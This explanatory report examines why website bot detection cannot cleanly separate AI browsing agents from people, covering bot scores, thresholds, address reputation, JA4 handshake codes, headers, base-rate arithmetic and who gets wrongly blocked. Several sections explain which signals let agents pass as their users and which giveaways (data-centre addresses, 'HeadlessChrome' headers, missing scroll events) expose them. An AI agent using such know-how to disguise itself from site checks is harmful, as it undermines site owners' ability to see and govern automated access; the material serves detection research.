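# Why bot detection cannot cleanly separate AI agents from people, and who gets wrongly blocked

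## How websites decide whether a visitor is a person, and what AI agents change

Bot detection estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a program, then admits, challenges or blocks the visit accordingly. Website owners use it because programs copy their content, try stolen passwords on their login forms, hoard limited stock and run up their server bills. Owners also deliberately admit many programs, since a shop that blocked Google's indexing software would drop out of Google's search results. Until recently, bot detection relied on the fairly sound assumption that people use ordinary browsers on ordinary internet connections and most programs do not.

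AI agents weaken that assumption. An AI agent is software in which a language model operates a web browser to carry out a task for a user, such as booking a flight. It often runs in the same kind of browser a person would use, and sometimes in the one its user already has open. Evidence that once pointed to a person can now also point to an agent, so a website owner who tightens the rules to catch agents risks turning away some people too.

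### From request to verdict

When a browser requests a page, the server has only partial evidence of who is asking, because the web does not require visitors to identify themselves. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a post by Cloudflare, one of the largest web delivery and security companies, groups this evidence by where it comes from. Some of it is unavoidable, because the server needs a return address on the internet (the IP address) to reply, and opening an encrypted connection reveals details of the software that opened it. Other evidence is optional for the visitor's software to send, such as a login or the User-Agent header, a line of text that names the browser. The server adds what it can observe, such as the time of day. Cloudflare calls all this information "inherently imprecise" because the site has no control over the visitor's machine.

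Once the page starts to load, a script inside it can then read the browser fingerprint, the combination of software and hardware properties a browser reveals, such as fonts, screen size and supported functions. The script can also record behavioural signals, meaning how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

When a visitor requests a product page from a shop that pays for Cloudflare's enterprise service, the request first reaches a Cloudflare data centre, where several detection engines examine it, according to Cloudflare's *Bot management*. One compares the request with a database of fingerprints that Cloudflare has already tied to malicious software. Another is a machine-learning model, trained on traffic from across the company's network, which uses the headers, the session so far and the browser's properties to estimate the probability that the visitor is human. A hidden script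 looks for headless browsers, which run under software control with no visible window. Cloudflare then gives the request a bot score from 1 to 99. According to its *Bot scores*, a 1 means that the company is quite certain the request was automated, and a 99 that it is quite certain a person sent it. Scores from 2 to 29 count as likely automated, and scores of 30 or more as likely human.

The border between those bands is imprecise. The fingerprint engine assigns a 29, one point below the human band, to traffic it has identified as automated while Cloudflare is still assessing how much that traffic overlaps with other visitors. Scores also drift as the model retrains, even if the shop changes nothing, so Cloudflare advises customers to recheck their rules. It also sets a cookie that smooths the score across all of one person's requests in a session.

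A score has no effect until a rule acts on it, and each rule needs a threshold score. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggests starting with rules that let through bots Cloudflare has verified (such as search engines), block a score of 1, and challenge scores from 2 to 29. A challenge is a further test, which may be a CAPTCHA (a visible puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software) or an invisible check that runs in the background. Owners can change the threshold, say to 20, or set different rules for the login page and the catalogue. Cloudflare leaves the choice to them, based on how willing they are to treat some people as bots. The same guidance includes a stricter rule that blocks every score under 30 on pages that people open in a browser. Someone who scores 25 would be challenged under the first set of rules but blocked under the stricter one. Cloudflare also warns that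 its scoring can be more sensitive to mobile traffic, so owners may want a lower threshold there.

Transparent Edge, another content delivery company, gives suspicious IP addresses higher scores and recommends setting the threshold for action between 75 and 90. It also warns that a lower threshold catches more addresses but may wrongly flag more people.

### Who sets the line

A site's owner formally decides whether a visitor is a person, but in practice a few companies make most of that decision. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put Cloudflare's reach at more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited sites. Most of those sites' owners never see the score Cloudflare gives each request. Cloudflare's free plan offers a single switch that challenges whatever it detects as a bot, across the whole site. Only enterprise customers with the full product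 can write rules based on the score.

Default settings matter a good deal because they apply to site owners who never change them. Cloudflare announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that from 15 September 2026, sites new to its network would by default block training crawlers and user-directed agents on pages that carry advertising, but still admit search crawlers.

Outside counts show the same concentration. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) found a bot-defence product on 5.7 million of 29.9 million live business domains, about 19%. Google's reCAPTCHA was on 3.6 million of them and Cloudflare's Bot Management on 2.1 million, while every other product was on far fewer.

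Many sites have no working defence against bots. In June 2026 DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, sent ten test bots to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited sites. About two-thirds of the sites (65.3%) stopped none of the bots, and 2.4% stopped all ten (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome has a commercial interest in that result, and the test covered only homepages, so a site that guards only its login page would look undefended. Even so, detection wrongly blocks people unevenly, on the minority of sites that run it strictly.

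### The kinds of automated visitor

The oldest kind of automated visitor is the scripted bot, a program that follows fixed steps on a website with no language model choosing its actions. Pingdom, a monitoring service that loads pages to check their performance, is a harmless example. Bots that try stolen passwords on login forms are also scripted.

AI crawlers fetch pages for a language model to use. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training. Others build an index for AI search, or fetch a single page when a user asks a question about it, as Perplexity-User does. Crawlers from the large companies generally identify themselves by name, so a website owner can allow or refuse each one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, points out that these controls miss agents that use a regular browser without giving such a name.

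A cloud agent uses a browser that runs on its provider's servers. Meta's Muse, which became fully available on 22 September 2026, gives each user's agent a virtual machine with a browser. DataDome found that 99.3% of requests in a sample of Muse's traffic came from cloud and delivery-network infrastructure. Few people browse from a data centre, so a cloud agent's IP address alone makes it stand out. Its provider can also have it sign its requests to show who runs it.

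A local agent runs in a browser on the user's own device. Some are complete browsers, and others, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, are extensions to a browser the user already has. The software sends the language model the current page's structure, a screenshot or both. The model replies with the next action, such as a click or some text to type. The software carries out that action through an automation interface, which lets a program control the browser without a mouse or keyboard, and then repeats the process.

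The model usually runs on the provider's servers, but the shop receives its requests from the user's browser. They travel over the user's home connection, so they carry the same address as the user's earlier visits. The User-Agent header is the ordinary one for Chrome, because the browser is Chrome. A site recognises a logged-in customer by a cookie stored in the browser, so an extension working in that browser has access to the customer's account, order history and saved payment card. The agent doesn't have to fake any of this. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) conclude in *FP-Agent*, a study of seven AI agents, that a site cannot tell such an agent from a person by address and User-Agent header. Any remaining evidence is in the finer properties of the browser and in how the agent types, scrolls and clicks.

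### Three questions inside one score

A bot score estimates whether a visit is automated. Website owners usually care more about who is responsible for the visit and whether it is harmful. Detection tends to treat all three as one question, because automation used to be decent evidence about the other two.

A perfect detector of automation would give the same score to an agent that checks the price of a kettle in five shops and a bot that tries password after password on a login form, even though they differ in the harm they do. People can also abuse a site by hand, with fake accounts or fraudulent orders. Cloudflare writes that "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them.

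Responsibility is easy to assign when one firm runs a crawler from its own machines, but harder with agents. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* separates "direct" bots, which only their operator can send, from "intermediary" bots, which a wide range of end users can direct. A shop may trust the company behind an intermediary agent but have no reason to trust the stranger using it. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about that end user. With a local agent, the account belongs to a known customer, but it is unclear whether the customer or the software chose the action.

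Whether a visit is harmful depends partly on what the owner wants. Cloudflare's list of permitted uses for verified bots includes price scraping and vulnerability scanning, though a scan the owner didn't order could help a thief find a way in. HUMAN Security, another detection company, treats some scraping for competitive intelligence as malicious, based on signs such as a false identity or a known attack pattern. AI agents make such signs less reliable. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), a summary of HUMAN's traffic data, reports that legitimate agents now browse products, create accounts and check out, all of which used to signal a malicious bot. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms.

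Detecting automation is still difficult because a local agent closely resembles its user, though some vendors consider it the easy part. Tim Chang, a vice president at the security company Thales, said that "the challenge is no longer identifying bots" but working out what the software is doing. That is what matters to a site's owner. A single visit may also involve both a person and an agent. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Cloudflare sees sessions shift from person to agent and back, as when a shopper browses by hand and leaves the checkout to an assistant.

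### Names for the errors

Four terms describe how well a detector works. The last column of the table applies them to an invented shop with 1,000 visits, 300 of them automated. The shop's detector flags 240 of the automated visits and 14 of the 700 visits by people.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all visits that are automated, before any test | 300 of 1,000, or 30% |
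| Detection rate | Share of automated visits that the system flags | 240 of 300, or 80% |
| False negative | An automated visitor treated as a person | 60 visits |
| False positive | A person treated as a bot | 14 people |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. All four terms concern only whether a visitor is automated, so if the shop blocks an agent that a paying customer sent, the block counts as a correct detection even though the shop has lost the sale.

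On a live site, nobody can fill in the last column, because nobody knows for certain who made each visit. Cloudflare lets its customers report errors of both kinds, but those customers are the site owners, and a person who is blocked may go elsewhere without telling them. Researchers avoid this problem by staging visits. Wang and colleagues built a test website and gave each AI agent and each of 56 student volunteers a separate copy, so they knew who had produced every click.

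### How much of the traffic is automated

Estimates of bots' share of web traffic run from about a quarter to well over half, mostly because companies count different things. Bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to Cloudflare figures compiled by TechnologyChecker on 1 October 2026. For webpages alone, Cloudflare's figure was 57.5% in June, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The figures differ because a browser that opens a page for a person also requests its images, scripts and fonts, which all count as human requests, while a crawler often requests only the page. Weiss and colleagues write that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, which fits Cloudflare's figure for webpages but not its figure for all requests.

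Thales found that 53% of traffic was automated on the applications it defends, where attacks concentrate. DataDome found 26.6% across its customers over the year to June 2026, but calls that a conservative lower bound because, for about 60% of those customers, another company's filter removes some bots first.

AI agents account for a tiny part of any of these totals. DataDome attributes 1.25% of its customers' requests to "AI agents", but most of those requests come from crawlers. Two of Meta's crawlers made half of the nearly 25 billion AI requests that DataDome counted in the third quarter of 2026. Agents that drive a browser made 58.2 million requests in September. The 1.25% corresponds to 52.7 billion requests over the year, which implies a total of roughly 350 billion a month, so September's agents made fewer than two requests in every ten thousand. Agent traffic is growing fast, though.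 The September figure was nearly five times August's, and HUMAN Security (2026) measured growth of 7,851% over 2025, from a base so low that agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic that December.

Each of these figures counts only the traffic that somebody recognised. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* defines the automated share that Cloudflare publishes as a grouping of bot scores, so the share wrongly includes people with suspicious scores and misses agents that pass for their users. Cloudflare's *Glossary* describes a count of AI crawlers and assistants based on a list of known User-Agent names, which leaves out anything that does not give its name. A change in the detector can also move the totals by itself. On 24 September 2026 the worldwide bot share jumped by about two points, with jumps the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker thinks a change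 in classification is the likely cause.

The gap is probably widest for local agents, which run on the user's device. ChatGPT's cloud browser and Muse, two of the largest sources of agent traffic in DataDome's September count, both run on servers, where agents are easy to recognise. Requests from Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in local agent, fell 65% between July and September. People may have used Comet less, or DataDome may have recognised less of its traffic. Either would lower the count.

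## Why no threshold removes both kinds of error

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more agents but also blocks more people. A better detector can catch more agents without blocking more people, but it cannot eliminate both kinds of error while some agents' visits look like some people's. The amount of overlap limits how accurate any detector can be.

Some overlap between people and agents is unsurprising because they reach websites with the same software. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared the ways people, scripted bots and agents can use the web, and found that agents can use nearly all of them. Akamai, a content delivery and security company, trained a model to recognise agents from their activity on a page. It found that the people the model wrongly flagged tended to have opened a page, clicked one link and left. Agents also go straight to their target, so such a short visit offers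 little to tell the two apart.

### The limit

Suppose a shop can sort every visit into four kinds and knows how often people and agents make each kind. The figures are invented.

| Kind of visit | Share of people's visits | Share of agents' visits |
|---|---|---|
| Browses widely, scrolls back and forth | 89% | 1% |
| Looks at two or three pages | 7% | 5% |
| Opens a page, clicks one link, leaves | 3% | 14% |
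| Goes straight to a form and fills it in | 1% | 80% |

The only setting on the detector is which kinds of visit it flags. If it flags only the visits that go straight to a form, it catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. Adding the one-link visits raises those rates to 94% and 4%, and adding the visits to two or three pages raises them to 99% and 11%. The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is 79 points, then 90, then 88. It is widest when the detector flags exactly the kinds of visit that agents make more often than people do, because flagging any other kind raises the false positive rate more than the detection rate.

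Statisticians call this widest possible gap the total variation distance between the two distributions, written TV(A, H), where A stands for agents and H for humans. It runs from 0, when agents and people behave identically, to 1, when they never produce the same kind of visit. The overlap gives the same number. The smaller figures from each row of the table add up to 10% (1 + 5 + 3 + 1), and subtracting that from 100% leaves 90%, or 0.9.

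A real site sees far more than four kinds of visit, but any detector still amounts to a choice of which visits to flag. So for every detector:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(A, H)

If the distance is 0.9 and a site will accept a false positive rate of 1%, it can detect at most 91% of agents. To detect 95%, it would have to wrongly flag at least 5% of people. A site may do worse than these limits. The shop in the table has a distance of exactly 0.9, yet it catches only 80% of agents at a 1% false positive rate.

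*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on detecting AI-written text, calculates the error of an ideal detector that knows both distributions exactly. If the two sources are equally common, its average error is half the overlap, or 5% in the shop's case. More training data and better models bring a real detector closer to that figure but never below it. The error disappears only if the two groups have no possible behavior in common. That is unlikely for a local agent that works in its user's own copy of Chrome, since the user could have opened the same pages and clicked the same buttons.

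### The dispute over AI-written text

The inequality is standard statistics. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply it to detectors of AI text, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* A common measure of detector quality is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one. They showed that this probability can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2.

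High values of this measure can mislead. At a distance of 0.89, the formula allows a nearly perfect value of 0.994, yet Sadasivan and colleagues point out that no detector at that distance can catch more than 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of human ones.

They also argued that the distance would shrink as language models improve. In their experiments, larger versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced text closer to human writing. They used a simplified measure of closeness because the true distance between two bodies of text is extremely hard to estimate.

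The same trend may not hold for web agents. Language models are trained to predict human writing, which directly rewards text that resembles it. Developers build agents to complete tasks, and an agent can do that well without moving a mouse the way a person does. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026) found that features meant to hide agents often made them easier to detect.

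Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one observation to use, such as a social media account's long history of posts. If each post is an independent sample from the same source, the overlap between human and machine histories shrinks exponentially as posts accumulate. The number of posts needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between single human and machine posts, so if that distance halves, the detector needs about four times as many posts. In one of their tests, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its score on the same quality measure from 73% to 97%.

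Suppose a feature appears in 60% of agents' actions on a website and 50% of people's. The distance between the two groups is only 0.1 for one action, which is nearly useless for telling them apart. It rises to about 0.7 for 100 independent actions and about 0.96 for 400.

The reply is mathematically correct, and it helps sites that can watch a visitor for a long time. Most bot detection has less data, because a site often has to decide on the first page or at the login form. Its observations are also far from independent, since reading the same browser fingerprint on a hundred pages gives no more information than reading it once. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples and found that the detector then needs more of them. If a shopper hands over to an AI assistant halfway through a visit, the observations also come from two sources.

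### When agents are rare

The limit concerns error rates within each group. A site owner looking at a list of flagged visits wants to know how many were people, which also depends on the base rate.

Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate screens 1,000,000 visits. If 2% of the visits come from agents, it flags 19,000 of the 20,000 agent visits and 9,800 of the 980,000 human visits, so 34% of the flagged visits are human. If 0.2% come from agents, it flags 1,900 agent visits and 9,980 human visits, so 84% of the flagged visits are human. The detector wrongly flags almost the same number of human visits in both cases, but it catches only a tenth as many agent visits in the second.

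This argument is older than AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson made it about systems that detect break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits them. The same limit applies to bot detection. Suppose 0.2% of visits come from agents and a detector catches 95% of them. To keep people to at most a tenth of the flagged visits, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 4,700 visits by people.

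The lower base rate is probably closer to the truth for now. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and identified 0.2% as AI agents, or 0.35% after removing other bots. Packer sells the detection service used for the count, which was two months old and had a few dozen customers. The count misses any agent that the service took for a person. But a low figure does little to help sell agent detection, and Packer checked it against data from Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records how visitors use websites. Clarity found 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 projects, or less than one per project per day. Packer estimates that this would be 0.25% of sessions if the average site had 10,000 a month, and 0.05% if it had 50,000.

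Higher figures often measure something else. Digiday reports that the company TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits, but that includes crawlers. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), the chief executive of HUMAN Security puts agents at about 2% of the traffic the company observed. But the 1.7% in the company's own report was a share of AI-driven traffic alone, so the share of all traffic must have been smaller. Clarity measured 88% growth in agent traffic over three weeks, so the base rate could still rise quickly.

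A site's owner may not notice this problem, because most of the visitors a detector flags are ordinary bots. Packer found that bots of all kinds made up 44% of visitors. Out of a million such visitors, a detector that caught 95% of bots and agents and wrongly flagged 1% of people would flag about 418,000 bots, 1,900 agents and 5,600 people. Only 1.3% of the flagged visitors would be people, but the site would have turned away about three people for every agent it caught.

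The ratio can be worse for a site that already blocks scripted bots and lowers its threshold only to catch agents. Suppose agents make 0.2% of the remaining million visits, and the change raises the detection rate from 50% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.2% to 1%. The site catches 900 more agents and wrongly flags about 8,000 more people, or nearly nine for each extra agent.

### One vendor's advertised figures

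Better detectors than the one in these examples may exist. Roundtable advertises that its behavioural detector, Proof of Human, detects 98.8% of agents with a 0.2% false positive rate. The table applies both detectors' rates to 1,000,000 visits.

| Detection rate / false positive rate | Agents' share of visits | Agents flagged | People flagged | People among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 1% | 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
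| 95% / 1% | 0.2% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |
| 98.8% / 0.2% | 5% | 49,400 | 1,900 | 4% |
| 98.8% / 0.2% | 2% | 19,760 | 1,960 | 9% |
| 98.8% / 0.2% | 0.2% | 1,976 | 1,996 | 50% |

At a base rate of 0.2%, about half of the visits that Roundtable's detector flagged would be people, even if it performed as advertised. The table includes a 5% row because Roundtable mainly serves online surveys, where it estimates that 5% to 30% of incoming sessions are contaminated. A high base rate is plausible there because fraudsters have a reason to fill in paid surveys many times. At 5%, the same detector would be right about nearly every visit it flagged.

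The advertised figures also come from a test that differs from live traffic. Roundtable built its model on 30,000 human sessions and 10,000 sessions by agents it built itself, and tested it on sessions held back from training. The overall accuracy of 99.3% is midway between the model's accuracy on agents and on people, which suggests that roughly half of the test sessions were agents. A 0.2% false positive rate would produce only 60 errors across all 30,000 human sessions, and some of those sessions were used for training. The estimate is therefore based on a few dozen wrongly flagged sessions at most, and it might miss a small group of people with a much higher error rate.

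A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because a detector that flagged everybody would score 100%. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared its own product with four others on scripted bots, browser automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Roundtable's product had the highest. The company did not test any of the products on people, and lists that as a limitation. It also notes that a site could in theory catch nearly every bot by adding enough CAPTCHAs and verification steps, but that this would produce many false positives.

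### The same people every time

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 2% of people fail a check 40% of the time, perhaps because they use a rare browser, and everyone else fails it 0.2% of the time. Out of a million people, the check wrongly flags 8,000 in the first group and 1,960 in the second. The average false positive rate is about 1%, but about 80% of the people wrongly flagged belong to the first group.

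Those people will also have trouble on other sites, because they use the same browser and connection and have the same habits everywhere. Across ten sites with similar checks, someone in the small group can expect to fail about four times, while 98% of everyone else would pass all ten. A few companies supply most of the detection, so the ten sites may well be using the same check.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, shows why such groups arise, using AI-text detectors at universities. There is no single distribution of human writing, since each student writes differently, and the detector does not know which student it is reading. The total variation limit therefore applies to each group separately:

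group's false positive rate ≥ detection rate − TV(A, group)

The same limit applies to websites. If a detector catches 95% of agents, it must also wrongly flag at least 40% of visits from any group of people whose visits lie at a distance of 0.55 from those of agents. No detector using the same evidence can get below 40% without catching fewer agents.

A site could instead promise that no individual will face a false positive rate above 1%. The person who most resembles an agent then limits how many agents the site can catch. If that person's distance from agents is 0.05, the detection rate is at most 6%. Garland stresses that nobody has measured these distances and that the examples show only the form of the trade-off.

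Text detectors can make large errors on particular groups. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of these human-written essays as AI-generated. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. But Schnell also cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for the essays in a graduate admissions test. Those detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. A general-purpose detector's errors against a group may therefore come from the detector and not from any real overlap between that group's writing and AI text.

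Collecting more evidence does not necessarily protect people in such groups. Someone who navigates by keyboard on the first page will probably do so on the twentieth, so a detector that compares them with the average person may rate them as more likely to be software with every page.

### What has to be measured

None of this determines how much today's agents and people overlap, but experiments can put a lower limit on the distance between them. Garland gives the rule that if a classifier has accuracy *a* when tested on equal numbers from both groups, the distance is at least 2*a* − 1. Roundtable's 99.3% would mean a distance of at least 0.986 between its engineered agents and the people in its test, though other agents may be much closer to people.

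Failed detection is weaker evidence that agents can't be told apart from people, because a poor detector can miss differences that exist. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), two neural networks trained to separate people from bots misclassified 39.1% and 34.5% of AI agents as people. A simpler model caught every agent in the same data by relying on incidental features such as missing scroll events. The study calls that kind of detection brittle, since it would fail if agents began to scroll. Even so, those agents were distinguishable from people, and the neural networks missed the difference. Similarly, Fayolle found that some of the six agents studied got past every anti-bot product tested, yet all six differed measurably from people in the combined properties of their connection, requests and browser.

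A site can also increase the distance between the two distributions by changing what it observes. Schnell contrasts a detector that inspects a finished essay with an examiner who can question the student and choose each question based on the previous answer. A CAPTCHA also questions the visitor, and a cryptographic signature adds evidence that ordinary browsing does not produce. The total variation limit still applies, but the distributions may be further apart.

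The distance also depends on the mix of agents. A detector that caught every cloud agent and one in three local agents would catch 90% of all agents if local agents made up 15% of the total. If their share rose to half, the detection rate would fall to 67%, even with no change in the detector or in any single agent.

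## Network addresses and request headers

A server can judge a visitor before the browser runs any of the page's code, using the address the request came from, the message that opened the encrypted connection, and the headers, which are lines of text a browser sends with each request. Checking these signals takes little work and exposes many scripted bots and cloud agents. It reveals very little about a local agent, which shares all these signals with its owner. Checking addresses also causes trouble for people who share one with many strangers.

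### The address

Public registers record which organisation holds each block of internet addresses, such as a broadband company, mobile operator, university or hosting company. Commercial lookup services add labels, for example that an address belongs to a data centre or has been used in attacks. Detectors combine this information into a reputation for each address. Spam, password guessing or heavy scraping from an address lowers its reputation, and a data-centre address may start with a poor one. Site owners then refuse or challenge addresses with a poor reputation. Many also use rate limiting, which caps the number of requests one address may make in a given time, whatever its reputation.

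Fayolle looked up the addresses of the six agents in the study described earlier. ChatGPT's cloud agent always connected from a single network, and the lookup service labelled 88% of its addresses as hosting. Two other cloud agents connected through home connections in the United States, each using about 35 networks, and the service labelled at most 2% of their addresses as hosting. So a cloud agent's address exposes it only if its provider connects directly from a data centre. If sites respond by distrusting the home addresses, they will also distrust the households that use them.

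A good address can also outweigh clear evidence of automation. Cloudflare's free bot filter admitted simple command-line programs whose headers identified them as automated. Fayolle attributes this to the university network the programs ran on, since the filter appeared to block only traffic from known data centres.

### The connection's opening message

Before a browser and a server can encrypt anything, the browser sends an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, that lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. The list depends on the software because Chrome and Firefox use different encryption libraries, and a Python script usually uses another. A widely used method called JA4 condenses the message into a short code.

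A detector can score that code by looking it up in a list of codes from known bots, or by giving a model the code's components, such as the number of encryption methods the visitor offers. It can also compare the code with the browser named in the headers. A visitor that claims to be Chrome but opens its connection the way a Python script does is probably not Chrome.

Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, trained two models on a public database of JA4 codes. One caught 9,840 of 10,043 bad bots in the test data (98%) and wrongly flagged 338 of 29,037 other records (1.2%). These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers labelled a record as a bad bot if its application field contained the word "bot", then included that same field among the model's inputs. However, their analysis ranked features of the handshake as the most influential.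 The 1.2% is also not a false positive rate for people, because the "benign" records are those without "bot" in the application field.

Jarad and Bıçakcı say the method stops working when a program controls a real copy of Chrome, because Chrome opens the connection and the code is the same as when a person uses Chrome. They rate the protection in this case as low or none.

In Fayolle's measurements, Claude for Chrome, a local agent, produced the same three JA4 codes as a person using the same version of Chrome. ChatGPT's cloud agent produced a code that no other visitor in the study had. The cloud agent offered more encryption methods (28) and fewer optional features (12) than most other visitors.

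This check could also block people, because one version of Chrome produced three different codes. The code changes with the transport protocol and with whether the browser is resuming an earlier connection or starting a new one. The most common code accounted for only 45% of the human visits with Chrome, so a site that accepted only that code would have refused the other 55%.

### Headers

Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers send the User-Agent header along with newer headers, called client hints, that repeat some of its information. The Accept-Language header lists the user's preferred languages.

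The simplest check is to search the request headers for the name of a known bot. A detector can also look for missing headers, or for contradictions between two headers or between the headers and the opening message. Jarad and Bıçakcı treat a missing Accept-Language header as a strong sign of a script, because browsers normally send one. These checks work best on software that doesn't disguise itself or does so carelessly, since the visitor's own machine writes the headers.

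A local agent passes checks of the network address, opening message and request headers because it works through its user's own browser and connection. Even if these checks were perfect, they would only confirm that a normal copy of Chrome is running on a home connection.

Fayolle also trained a model to identify the software behind each visit, with people as one of the possible answers. It was right 60% of the time given only the address, 45% given only the JA4 code, and 81% given both. With both, it identified the cloud agents perfectly. Its remaining errors were among visitors on the researchers' own laptops, where the local agents, scripted browsers and people all shared the same connections, as a local agent and its owner normally do. Accuracy rose to 99% only when the model also had the browser properties that page code can read.

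### What 10,000 sites did

In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) tested from the University of Bamberg how often sites act on these signals. They were concerned with research on the web, which relies on automated browsers. Of 81 such studies they reviewed, 83% did not discuss whether sites had blocked the browser.

Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, their software opened the home pages of the 10,000 most popular sites in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. It ran each browser both headless and with a visible window, and did not try to hide that a program was in control. All the visits came from one data centre in Nuremberg, with a new address after every 1,000 sites. The researchers counted a site as refusing a visit if it returned one of three error codes, meaning "forbidden", "too many requests" and "service unavailable".

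| Browser | Sites that loaded | Sites that refused | Refusals as a share of all 10,000 | Refusals as a share of sites that loaded or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 5,550 | 1,521 | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Chromium, with window | 6,435 | 721 | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| Firefox, headless | 6,462 | 678 | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox, with window | 6,457 | 677 | 6.8% | 9.5% |

The last column leaves out more than 2,000 sites per browser that failed for other reasons, such as a domain that no longer worked, so it better reflects how often working sites block automated browsers.

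Headless Chromium did worse mainly because its User-Agent header and client hints both contain the word "HeadlessChrome". Firefox does not send client hints. Among the sites that responded to Chromium both with and without a window, 772 refused only the headless version and 14 refused only the version with a window. For Firefox the numbers were 15 and 12.

To test whether the headers were the cause, the researchers revisited 798 sites that had returned "forbidden" only to headless Chromium, this time giving it the same headers as Chromium with a window. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75%) admitted it and 194 still refused. The second visit was on a later day, so a few of the 590 might have admitted it anyway. Even so, most of the extra refusals evidently depended on a label that headless Chromium sends in its headers, and a local agent in its user's own Chrome never sends that label.

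The other three browsers' refusals are harder to explain, because their headers looked fairly ordinary and a server usually sends an error code before page code runs. The data-centre address is an obvious possible cause. If so, a person whose VPN used the same data centre would have been refused by some of the same sites. Some sites may also have refused foreign visitors or been misconfigured. Of the 1,554 sites that refused at least one of the four browsers, 282 refused every browser they responded to, and the researchers do not count those as bot detection. They attribute the other 82% to bot detection because the error page carried a detection company's signature (919 sites) or because the site refused some browsers and admitted others (353 sites).

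The company that delivers a site predicted refusal much better than the site's popularity did. Among sites on Cloudflare's network, 37.0% refused at least one of the four browsers, compared with 26.4% on Akamai's, 16.3% on Amazon's, 15.6% on Fastly's, 14.8% on Microsoft's and 5.1% on Google's. Gundelach and colleagues link these differences to default settings. Cloudflare switches bot detection on in its free plans, while Amazon's customers must choose and pay for it. Of the 110 Akamai sites that refused a browser, 103 sent a generic error page that named no detection company, so a person who received it could not tell a bot filter from a broken server.

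Sites check for automation more often than they refuse visitors, so many collect evidence of automation that they do not yet use to block anyone. The researchers could observe the page code on 7,944 sites. On 34% of these, the code read the browser setting that shows whether a program is in control. On 46%, it looked for at least one property that only automated browsers have.

The study has no false positive rate because nobody visited the same sites by hand to see how many would also refuse a person. It tested only home pages, from one data-centre network in one country, and it misses sites that send automated visitors altered content instead of an error. The visitors were scripted bots, so the 7% and 15% are not detection rates for AI agents. A local agent on a home connection would probably be refused less often, since it has neither the data-centre address nor the revealing header.

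### One address for a whole neighbourhood

Address reputation works best when each address stands for one household, but many people share an address with other households. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Internet providers responded with carrier-grade address sharing, also known as CGNAT. Just as a home router lets a family's devices share one address, CGNAT lets hundreds or thousands of a provider's customers appear to websites as one address. Mobile operators use it heavily. Customers don't choose it and usually don't know about it.

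When many people share an address, rate limiting can block some who have done nothing unusual. Suppose a shop's website allows 100 requests a minute from each address. A family will rarely reach that limit. But if 300 phone customers share an address and each makes one request in the same minute, the site will refuse about 200 of those requests.

In *One IP address, many users* (October 2025), Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed measured how often this happens. They first had to find the shared addresses, because nothing in a request shows that its address is shared. They collected more than 200,000 known carrier-shared addresses, 180,000 addresses belonging to VPNs and similar services, and nearly 900,000 unshared addresses, then trained a model to tell them apart. The best clue was variety, since many people behind one address use many different browsers and visit many unrelated sites.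 The model was 98% accurate on test data.

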